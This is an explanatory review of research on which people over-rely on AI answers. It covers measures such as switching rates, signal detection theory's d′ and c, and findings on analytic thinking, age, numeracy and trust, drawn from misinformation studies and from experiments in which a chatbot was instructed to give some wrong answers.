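# Which users over-rely on AI answers, and what predicts it

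## What counts as over-relying on an AI answer, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Lawyers over-relied on a chatbot when they filed a court brief with six cases it had invented, and a programmer over-relies on AI by accepting AI-written code with a security hole. Under-reliance means rejecting an AI answer that is right. Both ideas predate chatbots; Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997. People differ in how often they make each error. Psychologists had asked whether people who believe false claims share some trait, such as a dislike of hard thinking or a weak grasp of the subject, before anyone asked the same about people who over-rely on AI.

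*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "over-reliance" through psychology, computer science and management research, and treats it as a behaviour. Trust in AI is an attitude, a person's stated willingness to depend on such systems. Someone in a hurry may accept an answer from a system they distrust. The paper also counts it as over-reliance when a person lets AI make a decision that a human should make. Experiments mostly leave out such cases and measure a person's over-reliance rate as the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts.

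### An experiment with planted errors

Researchers can count how often users accept an AI's errors only if the AI makes errors, and AI systems now make very few on some of the questions psychologists often use. One common source is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. On 150 questions of this type, people got 38% right and ChatGPT-4 got 96%, according to figures in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026). Jev, a newer system, got 99% right when it chose among four options. An experimenter who relied on such a system's own errors would collect almost no data.

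Some researchers measure over-reliance by planting errors in the AI's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people CRT-style problems and a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot and whether to follow its answers. Across three such experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. Other researchers use errors that a model actually made. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge claims from fact-checking websites, then picked eight claims, half of which the model had judged wrongly. For each claim, the 208 participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

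Measurement also depends on when people see the AI's answer. In one design, people answer first, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own. In the other, they see the AI's answer from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the answer-first design in 20 of them (a few used both). This design lets researchers see what the AI changed. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions people don't give their own answer before the AI comes in, and that a first guess can anchor the final answer.

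Another concern is that answer-first experiments may well understate how often people over-rely on AI when they type a question into a chatbot and read the reply. Asking people for their own answer first is a well-known way to reduce over-reliance. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, so most of these experiments already include a safeguard.

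### Why the measures disagree

Researchers can measure reliance on AI answers in at least four ways. When the AI is wrong, they can record how often a person's final answer matches the AI's (agreement) and how often it is correct anyway (accuracy). They can also record how often the person drops a first answer for the AI's (switching) and whether the person opens the sources behind the AI's answer (checking).

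Different measures of over-reliance can give different results for the same set of answers. Suppose someone answers 20 questions, then sees an AI's answers, ten right and ten wrong, and can change their own. On the ten questions the AI gets wrong, the person had already made the same mistake on four and was right on six, but switches to the AI's wrong answer on two of those six. The person therefore ends up agreeing with six of the ten wrong answers, or 60%, and switches from right to wrong in two of six cases, or 33%. One formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list divides those two switches by all the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. If the person also disagreed at first with four of the AI's right answers, the result is two in ten, or 20%.

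Much of the gap comes from the four shared mistakes, and researchers don't agree on what to call them. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three schools. The oldest calls a shared mistake over-reliance, another has no label for it, and a third calls it "detrimental reliance". As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) puts it, the argument for leaving shared mistakes out is that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer matches the AI's.

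The choice between the agreement rate and the switching rate affects who appears to over-rely. People who are poor at a task make more of the same mistakes as the AI, so they have higher agreement rates even if the AI never changes their minds. Any trait that goes with being good at the task will then seem to protect against AI errors. The agreement rate is still the right measure of who ends up with a false answer, which is mostly what a safeguard is meant to prevent. The switching rate comes closer to showing which of those errors the AI caused.

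When the AI is wrong in a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects its answer is correct, so accuracy and agreement with the AI measure the same thing. With open answers the two can differ, because a person can reject the AI's error and then make a different one. However, accuracy can also be compared with that of people who have no AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised scores by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong.

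When the answer is a number, people can switch partway to the AI's figure. Researchers measure this with the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first guess toward the AI's figure, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 40, gets 60 from the AI and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

Of the four measures, checking is the least closely tied to over-reliance. How often people check depends heavily on the interface. Warren and colleagues put the evidence for each verdict one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened all of it for every claim. In earlier studies, where the evidence sat behind links to other sites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. More checking also doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Among participants who saw no written explanation of the AI's verdict, 83% opened everything, against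 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. Yet the three groups used wrong verdicts at similar rates, about 36%, 32% and 39%. The explanations may have partly substituted for the evidence, or people may have read the evidence and missed the problem, but we can't tell which from the clicks alone.

### Discrimination ability and acceptance tendency

A low over-reliance rate can come from spotting errors or from saying no to nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two. It needs two numbers for each person, the share of right AI answers accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted:

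d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the z-value for the share of right answers a person accepts minus the z-value for the share of wrong answers they accept. It measures discrimination, or how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts both at the same rate scores 0, whether that rate is 10% or 90%. A second statistic, c, measures the tendency to accept answers, which researchers call response bias. It is the average of the two z-values with the sign reversed, so it is negative for people who accept readily and positive for those who tend to refuse. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to AI advice. Research on misinformation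 makes the same distinction, and a meta-analysis of that work treats the two separately because a trait can affect one without affecting the other.

Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The z-values are 0.63 and −0.37, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.13. As a group, they had a fair ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones and a slight tendency to accept them. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so an individual's over-reliance rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which is a coarse basis for calling anyone a heavy over-relier.

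### Three users of one AI

In this example, an AI gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. A user who rejects a right answer ends up wrong, and a user who rejects a wrong one finds the right answer half the time. User A accepts everything. User B is wary and accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. User C accepts 76 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. In the last column of the table, each user's acceptance rates stay the same, but the AI is right only half the time.

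| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance rate) | d′ | Final score, AI 80% right | Final score, AI 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 65% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | 82% | 62.5% |

B over-relies half as much as A but scores 15 points lower. B gains five correct answers by rejecting ten of the AI's wrong ones, but loses 20 by rejecting 20 right ones. C has a higher acceptance tendency than B, accepting 84 of the AI's answers to B's 70, but accepts fewer of the wrong ones because C has better discrimination ability.

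(A's d′ needs a footnote of sorts. The z-value of 100% is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. The usual repair, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies to a different kind of judgment, adds half an acceptance to each count and one to each total. For A that produces a d′ of about 0.5, although A draws no distinction at all, purely because the AI gave four times as many right answers as wrong ones. With equal numbers the repair gives 0, as it should.)

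With the less accurate AI, A no longer does better than B. A accepts 50 wrong answers and ends at 50%. B keeps 37.5 right answers on average and gets another 12.5 right by rejecting wrong ones, which also comes to 50%. C reaches 62.5%.

Deferring to the AI makes more sense when the AI is more accurate. C outscores A only while the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, A scores 95% and C just under 92%, because of every 100 answers C rejects nearly five right ones and corrects only one or two wrong ones. Berger and colleagues find the same pattern in a general model, where readiness to accept the AI's answers raises the final score if the AI is more accurate than the person and can lower it if the AI is less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show how little the number of accepted answers determines a person's score, using the example of an AI that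 is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts seven of its ten answers could finish anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven they accept.

People often behave more like B than A. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. Those shares imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answers more often. The 34% and 80% figures cover only disagreements, so they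 leave out errors that the person and the AI shared. Still, they are a reason not to assume that over-reliance is always the larger problem.

The example also shows how an experiment can make people look over-reliant. Someone whose everyday AI is right 95% of the time may have reasonably learned to accept its answers. If that person joins a study where half the answers are wrong and isn't told so, the same habit counts as severe over-reliance.

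Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads to contradictions. If people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who tally the mistakes in such experiments have found that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong AI answers, which the usual definition calls over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. They count this as over-reliance only to the extent that it exceeds the rate an ideally rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. They then divide the person's lost score into a part from relying too much or too little overall and a part from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong occasions. By this standard, user A may not over-rely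 at all, provided that A's own answers are worse than the AI's and nothing in the questions hints at which AI answers are wrong.

Their definition is better for judging whether a person behaved unreasonably, but it is harder to apply because it requires the person's own answer to each question and an estimate of what an ideal reasoner could have inferred. Thirteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report some version of the simpler measure. A high rate on that measure means that the person accepted many of the AI's errors, whether or not they had a good way to catch them.

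### Measuring the person

Studies of who over-relies compare these rates with scores on tests and questionnaires. The CRT, which also supplies task problems, is used here to measure analytic thinking, or how readily someone stops to check a first impulse. If a study uses CRT-style problems as the task and CRT scores as the trait, part of any correlation arises because both measure the same thing. Many participants have also seen the CRT's bat-and-ball problem before. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues for fresher items. One that appears in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) describes an athletics team that has won 60 medals, with tall members winning three times as many as short ones, and asks how many the short members won. The correct answer is 15, but 20 is tempting.

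Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People rate how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. These self-reports correlate with scores on the CRT, which tests how people actually respond to problems that have a tempting wrong answer.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying much on schooling. A typical item asks for the next number in the series 2, 5, 11, 23 (47, since each number is twice the last plus one) or the missing piece of a visual pattern. Numeracy is the more practical ability to understand and use numbers, percentages and risks. For example, a question might ask what percentage of tickets win a car if one in 1,000 does. The answer is 0.1%, and a fair number of adults get it wrong.

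Studies often report results as odds ratios. If 40% of one group accept a wrong answer, the odds of acceptance are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 25% of another group do, the odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. The odds ratio is 2, although the first group is only 1.6 times as likely to accept. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. When the predictor is a scale, the odds ratio usually describes a one-point increase, and it is multiplied by itself for each further point. For example, if the odds ratio is 0.8 for each extra CRT problem solved, and a person who solves none accepts half of all wrong answers, a person who solves three would be expected to accept about 34%.

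### Answers that nobody can mark

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with a chatbot fit poorly with the approaches above, which assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Influence builds up over many turns, so there may be no single moment when the user accepts an answer. A long reply can also be partly right and partly wrong, and a user may keep its argument but reject its recommendation. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text users keep in their own writing, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and recording whether users check sources or ask follow-up questions.

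Over-reliance is even harder to measure on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage, because there is no answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that a person over-relies if they follow the AI and do not reach the outcome they wanted, perhaps weeks later. Researchers can observe that outcome, but it depends partly on luck, since good advice sometimes turns out badly, and the person may come to want something different in the meantime. A study of personal questions can record how readily people follow the advice, but without wrong answers to count, it cannot calculate an over-reliance rate in the sense that the experiments use.

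## Who believes false claims when no AI is involved?

Psychologists who study belief in false claims usually work with news headlines already known to be true or false. They take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones mostly from mainstream outlets, then ask people to judge whether each is true. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the individual answers from 31 such US experiments, with 11,561 people and 256,337 judgements. Most research reports only accuracy. Having the individual answers let Sultan and colleagues measure separately how well people told true headlines from false ones and how readily they accepted headlines as true. They could also estimate the effect of each personal trait while holding the others constant.

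People believed 69% of the true headlines and 33% of the false ones. As a group they leaned toward neither belief nor disbelief, and their average d′ was 1.19. For each of three traits, the table gives two estimates, both on the same scale as d′. Each estimate compares people one standard deviation above the average with people one standard deviation below it. For age, this compares roughly 57-year-olds with 26-year-olds. A positive figure for acceptance tendency means that people higher in the trait call headlines true more readily, so its sign is the opposite of c's. The last two columns convert the estimates into percentages for someone who is average in other respects.

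| Trait | Effect on discrimination ability | Effect on acceptance tendency | False headlines believed, low → high on the trait | True headlines believed, low → high on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic thinking (CRT) | +0.66 | −0.19 | 36% → 19% | 69% → 74% |
| Age | +0.38 | −0.19 | 33% → 21% | 71% → 71% |
| Education | +0.07 (not credible) | +0.10 | 26% → 28% | 69% → 74% |

(These percentages describe a typical person judging a typical headline, so they centre on about 27% of false headlines believed, a little below the raw average of 33%.)

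Analytic thinking, measured by the Cognitive Reflection Test, made the most difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones. High scorers were much better at this, and they were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. Older people were also better than younger people at telling the two apart and more inclined to call any headline false. For true headlines these two effects of age cancel out, so a 57-year-old believes as many true headlines as a 26-year-old but far fewer false ones.

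More educated people believed slightly more headlines of both kinds. The estimate for discrimination was "not credible", meaning that the data don't rule out an effect of zero (the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.13). But the model holds CRT scores constant, so any benefit schooling has by making people more analytic would count toward analytic thinking. However, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, lists higher education among the traits associated with less belief in misinformation.

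Democrats told true headlines from false ones better than Republicans did, by 0.42, and women were very slightly more likely than men to call headlines false. Less expectedly, results also differed between two websites that researchers use to recruit participants. People from MTurk did better than people from Lucid by 0.60, a difference nearly as large as the one between strong and weak analytic thinkers. The reason isn't fully known, but MTurk participants may pay more attention or have more practice at such tasks. Either would be a reason for care when comparing results from different samples.

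### Three ways to believe something false

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) splits susceptibility to misinformation into three factors. The first, truth sensitivity, is the same as discrimination ability. The second, acceptance threshold, is the inverse of acceptance tendency, so a person with a low threshold believes most claims. The third, myside bias, is the difference between a person's thresholds for claims that suit their views and claims that don't.

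In Hubeny and colleagues' first study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. To see how much each factor mattered, the researchers calculated it from half of the items and used it to predict which false claims people believed in the other half. Using the same answers for both steps would have made the prediction circular. All three factors contributed. For political headlines, the acceptance threshold was the strongest factor or close to it, and it always outweighed truth sensitivity.

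Participants also completed 15 measures of personality and thinking style. Four of these predicted belief in false claims in both studies, all through truth sensitivity. CRT scores correlated with truth sensitivity at 0.30 and 0.32. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions, correlated with it at 0.28 and 0.37. People were worse at telling true claims from false ones if they were prone to conspiracy theories or found depth in randomly generated, profound-sounding sentences. A further analysis suggested that the four measures mostly reflect one underlying disposition.

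None of the 15 measures predicted either acceptance threshold or myside bias in both studies. This makes it hard to identify gullible people with a questionnaire, because much of what makes someone believe false claims is a general readiness to believe, which the usual tests don't detect. Even for truth sensitivity, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people.

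The link between analytic thinking and discrimination is among the best-established findings in this field. Arechar, Allen and colleagues tested 34,286 people in 16 countries with claims about COVID-19 and found the link in every country. Whether analytic people are also warier in general is less certain. Sultan and colleagues found that they are, while Hubeny and colleagues found no relation. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues found only small links between acceptance tendency and any of their trait measures (*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, 2026).

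Puebla and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for why CRT scores are predictive, that high scorers stop and think. Their 634 participants, nearly all students at Chilean universities, judged 32 COVID-19 headlines, half of them while holding a five-digit number in memory. If careful thought at that moment protects people, the distraction should have made them believe more false headlines. It slowed them down and hurt their recall of the digits, but it did not make them believe more false headlines. Remembering five digits may have been too easy to prevent careful thought. Alternatively, high scorers may mostly have better knowledge, or better rules of thumb about what sounds plausible, so they don't need to think hard on the spot. Sultan and colleagues also say it is unclear what the CRT measures.

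### Why older adults judge headlines better but share more false ones

Older adults fare much worse in studies of online behavior. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, people aged 65 and over were seven times more likely than 18-to-29-year-olds to share fake news on Facebook and twice as likely to be exposed to it on Twitter, according to figures in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*. They also visit more low-quality news sites.

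These findings can all be true, because sharing a story is not the same as believing it. People sometimes pass on a story they know is false because it is entertaining or will please their friends. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that older adults may have aims other than accuracy when they communicate, but add that nobody has yet explained the paradox.

The number of false claims a person believes also depends on how many they see. Participants in the experiments all see the same headlines, but each person sees a different mix online. Suppose a younger person sees 100 false headlines and believes 33% of them, while an older person sees 200 and believes 21%. The older person would end up with 42 false beliefs and the younger person with 33, even though the older person judges headlines better.

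Many researchers blame weak digital skills when older people visit poor-quality websites and share what they find there. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) summarises an account by the psychologists Nadia Brashier and Daniel Schacter that adds two other factors, cognitive decline and changes in whom people trust as they age. Cognitive decline can weaken memory of where a claim came from, so that the claim seems true merely because it is familiar. These factors might explain what older people visit and share, but they can't explain why older people judge headlines better than younger people do. Greater knowledge and long experience of news are likelier explanations for that, but Sultan and colleagues measured neither.

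Their result may also overstate how well older people do, since those who sign up for online experiments are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. Some studies find only half of the pattern. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024), older adults were warier than younger adults but not clearly more discerning. They rated every kind of headline, real or fake, as less accurate than younger adults did, but the two groups did not differ reliably in the gap between their ratings of real and fake ones.

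Still, young people did poorly in other large datasets. *"Hot Paper" Spotlight* (2025), from PANGEA Lab, a psychology group at the University of British Columbia, reports that Generation Z and less educated people were more vulnerable to misinformation in a test of over 66,000 people in 24 countries. The participants were volunteers who came to a test website, according to PsyPost's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility large scale study finds*, so they don't represent their countries. The University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test* describes an American poll that used the same test, in which people under 30 who spent the most time online scored worst.

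### Numeracy and knowledge of the subject

The best-known evidence on numeracy comes from early in the pandemic. For *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, Roozenbeek, Schneider and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,000 people in the UK, Ireland, the United States, Spain and Mexico. Participants rated the reliability of six false claims, including that 5G networks may make people more susceptible to the virus and that gargling salt water reduces the risk of infection. They also took a short numeracy test, which included picking the highest chance from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

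More numerate people found the false claims less reliable in all five countries. With the predictors on a common scale, the pooled coefficients were −0.40 for numeracy, −0.24 for trust in scientists and −0.21 for age. Education had almost no effect (0.04, in the direction of more belief). Older people believed the claims less in every country except Mexico, where they believed them slightly more.

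Roozenbeek and colleagues treat numeracy as a sign of critical thinking in general, which would explain why it helps even though none of those examples requires arithmetic. They didn't give participants the CRT, so they couldn't check whether numeracy adds anything to analytic thinking, and the two are hard to separate in any case. Hubeny and colleagues added four items without numbers because the original CRT consists entirely of mathematical problems. Some of the effect that other studies attribute to analytic thinking may therefore be due to numeracy, or the other way round.

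One study does favour numeracy. *Factors associated with COVID-19 misinformation rebuttal among college students* (2023) found that both numeracy with health information and a tendency to think reflectively predicted Chinese students' susceptibility to misinformation at the more lenient of two cut-offs. At the stricter cut-off, numeracy remained a predictor but reflective thinking did not. A single descriptive study of students can't settle the question.

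Roozenbeek and colleagues' index is also limited because it contains only false claims, so it can't show whether people who reject them can tell true claims from false ones or just distrust everything. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (2026), a review of the health research, adds that such ratings can reflect what people have heard before or their existing attitudes more than their ability to evaluate a claim.

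The evidence on domain expertise is thinner still. *Online Health Misinformation Susceptibility Increases Health Risk Behaviors and Vaccine Hesitancy* (2026) cites research that found nurses with a master's degree or doctorate were less susceptible to false health claims. That research at least compares people within one profession, but a degree is only a rough sign of what someone knows about a topic such as vaccines. In the study of Chinese students, basic health literacy predicted susceptibility at both cut-offs.

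Comparing topics is a more indirect way to test whether knowledge protects people. If it does, they should do worse on subjects that few of them have studied. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, showed 3,025 Italians six headlines each and found this pattern, with people doing better on the war in Ukraine than on climate change or vaccination. But Sultan and colleagues found that people told true headlines from false ones about equally well whether the topic was politics, COVID-19 or general health. Neither team tested what individual participants knew about the topic.

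Van der Linden and colleagues report that people find a claim more believable after hearing it repeatedly, even if it contradicts something they already know. In six of the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, participants reported whether they had seen each headline before. Familiarity with a headline, which is different from knowledge of its subject, raised acceptance tendency by 1.03, more than three times the effect of any factor in the main analysis. It made people more likely to believe both true and false headlines, and did not credibly change discrimination.

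### Does enjoying thought help, or only being good at it?

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, are often better at judging news. In a study of Italians by Bertolotti and colleagues, people who reported less of this enjoyment were worse at telling real headlines from fake ones. But the study did not include cognitive ability as a predictor, and people who reason well may also enjoy reasoning, so ability could explain the entire link.

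Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, measured both. Their participants, 355 German speakers in one experiment and 725 in another, read about a fictitious Estonian company that let its staff choose their own working hours. One group read that the scheme had lost the company money. Everyone then solved ten logic problems, such as what follows from "if P or Q, then R" and "P", as a measure of fluid intelligence. Afterward, a fact-checking message told the group that had read about the losses that the story was wrong and that expired supply contracts had caused them.

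In both experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence revised their opinion of flexible hours more after the correction. The relation was weak (standardised coefficients of 0.15 and 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect relation), and in the first experiment it was only just significant. Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, had no significant effect of its own in either experiment, even after Hutmacher and colleagues replaced a four-item questionnaire with the full 16-item one. In the second experiment, it may have made up for lower ability, because fluid intelligence no longer predicted the size of the revision among people who enjoyed thinking most. The first experiment did not show this pattern.

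So need for cognition probably adds little once ability is held constant, though the direct evidence is about how people respond to a correction, not how well they spot a false claim unaided. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (2020), a study of logic problems, is evidence against this. Older participants were worse at judging whether a conclusion followed when it clashed with their beliefs, and need for cognition and working memory each helped to explain this. When the conclusion fitted their beliefs, only need for cognition helped to explain their poorer performance.

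### When analytic people are more partisan

Political fit had a large effect on what people believed. In Sultan and colleagues' analysis, people's tendency to accept a headline as true was 0.29 higher when it suited their party, but political fit had no credible effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Democrats and Republicans did not differ in this. The effect on acceptance was 0.16 stronger among analytic people, a result the researchers call motivated reflection. The usual explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at finding grounds to accept what they want to believe and dismiss what they don't.

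The same estimates imply that more analytic people believe fewer false headlines whichever party the headlines suit, so they don't suggest that analytic thinking backfires. Leaving out the effects that weren't credible, a person with a high CRT score believes about 24% of false headlines that suit their party and 14% of those that don't. For a person with a low score, the figures are about 40% and 32%. Party makes a slightly larger difference for the high scorer (about 10 percentage points, compared with 8), but the high scorer still believes a smaller share of the false headlines that suit their party than the low scorer does of those that don't.

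The effect is disputed. Studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it, and Sultan and colleagues advise caution because it is small. Researchers have also tested the idea with different abilities, including numeracy, education and intelligence, which may not relate to bias in the same way. Hubeny and colleagues found no significant relation between CRT scores and myside bias in two studies, and the correlations had opposite signs (0.11 and −0.12). It seems safest to say that analytic thinking doesn't protect against political bias, though whether it makes the bias worse is still unknown.

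People have often already seen the headlines that suit their politics, so familiarity may explain some of the belief that seems to come from party loyalty.

### From headlines to AI answers

Participants in these experiments read headlines they didn't ask for, with no supporting reasons, and the task makes clear that some are false. People who ask an AI a question have chosen the source, often because they don't know the answer. They get a fluent response with reasons attached and no cue to look for mistakes.

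Wariness also affects accuracy differently when an AI is usually right. Almost all the headline experiments use equal numbers of true and false items, so someone who leans toward disbelief rejects about as many additional true claims as false ones. With a usually correct AI, the same leaning makes them reject more additional correct answers than wrong ones, as it did for the wary user B in the earlier example. The general suspicion that helps older adults with false headlines could therefore make them less accurate with a good AI, while getting better at telling true claims from false ones would help with both.

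The cues to accuracy also differ between headlines and AI answers. People were better at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.44, when the experimenters displayed the source, presumably because some outlets are more reliable than others. A chatbot's right and wrong answers all have the same source, so knowing the source doesn't help users tell them apart. People also tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth, which is one explanation for why familiar headlines seem true, and an AI's errors can be as easy to read as its correct answers. But political loyalty should matter much less for a question about a drug dose or a line of code.

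The effect of AI explanations is hard to predict. They give an analytic person something to check, which a headline doesn't, but a plausible explanation may also make checking seem unnecessary. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind, but questioning an answer from a system that has usually been right may take a different habit.

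## Do analytic thinkers resist wrong AI answers?

People who score well on the CRT are better at telling true headlines from false ones, so they might also be better at spotting wrong AI answers. Shaw and Nave tested this most directly, in three experiments that gave people CRT-style problems and a chatbot that was right or wrong at random. They call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

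The term "surrender" comes from a theory that adds AI to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). System 3 is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with "cognitive offloading", such as using a calculator for one step while still directing the reasoning. Surrender overlaps with over-reliance, but it describes how someone reached an answer and includes accepting right answers without thought. The experiments recorded what people answered and whether they opened the chatbot, so they measure over-reliance more directly than surrender.

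### Three experiments with an optional chatbot

In the first experiment, 359 people recruited through a university laboratory typed answers to seven problems. A third worked alone. The others had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) next to each problem and could ask it anything or ignore it. For each problem, the chatbot gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include problems on which people never consulted the chatbot, since they opened it only slightly more than half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly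 as the number of wrong answers grew. Still, the chatbot helped on balance, since people who had it scored about 51% overall even though it was wrong on around half the problems.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused people's mistakes. Nobody gave an answer before consulting it, so the figure is an agreement rate and includes mistakes people would have made anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all problems, but people opened the chatbot on only 53% of the problems where it was wrong. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points on the problems where they did open it. By this rough calculation, the chatbot was probably the cause in about a third of the cases where people gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot.

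The second experiment tested time pressure. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on every problem except one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third experiment, 450 people had no time limit, but some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot once they had opened it. The d′ values, calculated here from the group percentages, measure how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

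| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | Accuracy without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | 45.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | 42.4% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | 64.2% |

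In most conditions, people could barely tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Time pressure lowered their accuracy by about 13 points on problems with the chatbot and 14 points on problems without it, but did not reliably change how selectively they followed its advice. The slightly negative d′ (a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones) may be due to chance.

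Financial incentives and feedback had a much larger effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they became more discriminating without becoming generally suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more. Besides motivating people, immediate feedback gives someone who has copied a wrong answer a good reason to doubt the next one.

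But the same participants also got much better at solving problems alone. Their accuracy without the chatbot was 22 points higher than that of people who got no incentives or feedback, while their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was only 15 points higher (45.5% against 30.7%). Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy to 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for the other group. Much of the extra rejection could have come from people working out the answer themselves and seeing that the chatbot's was different.

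### Which traits predicted surrender

After the problems, participants completed short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments and measured how closely each person's accuracy tracked the chatbot's. On average, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. A higher odds ratio means a person's score depended more on the chatbot.

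Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied this ratio by 2.81, compared with 0.83 for need for cognition and 0.69 for fluid intelligence. For someone one standard deviation above average in trust, the odds would be about 45 times higher when the chatbot was right, compared with about 13 times for someone equally far above average in need for cognition and 11 times for fluid intelligence. All three traits made a difference in the expected direction, but trust made a much larger one than the two thinking traits. The estimate for need for cognition was only just significant (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

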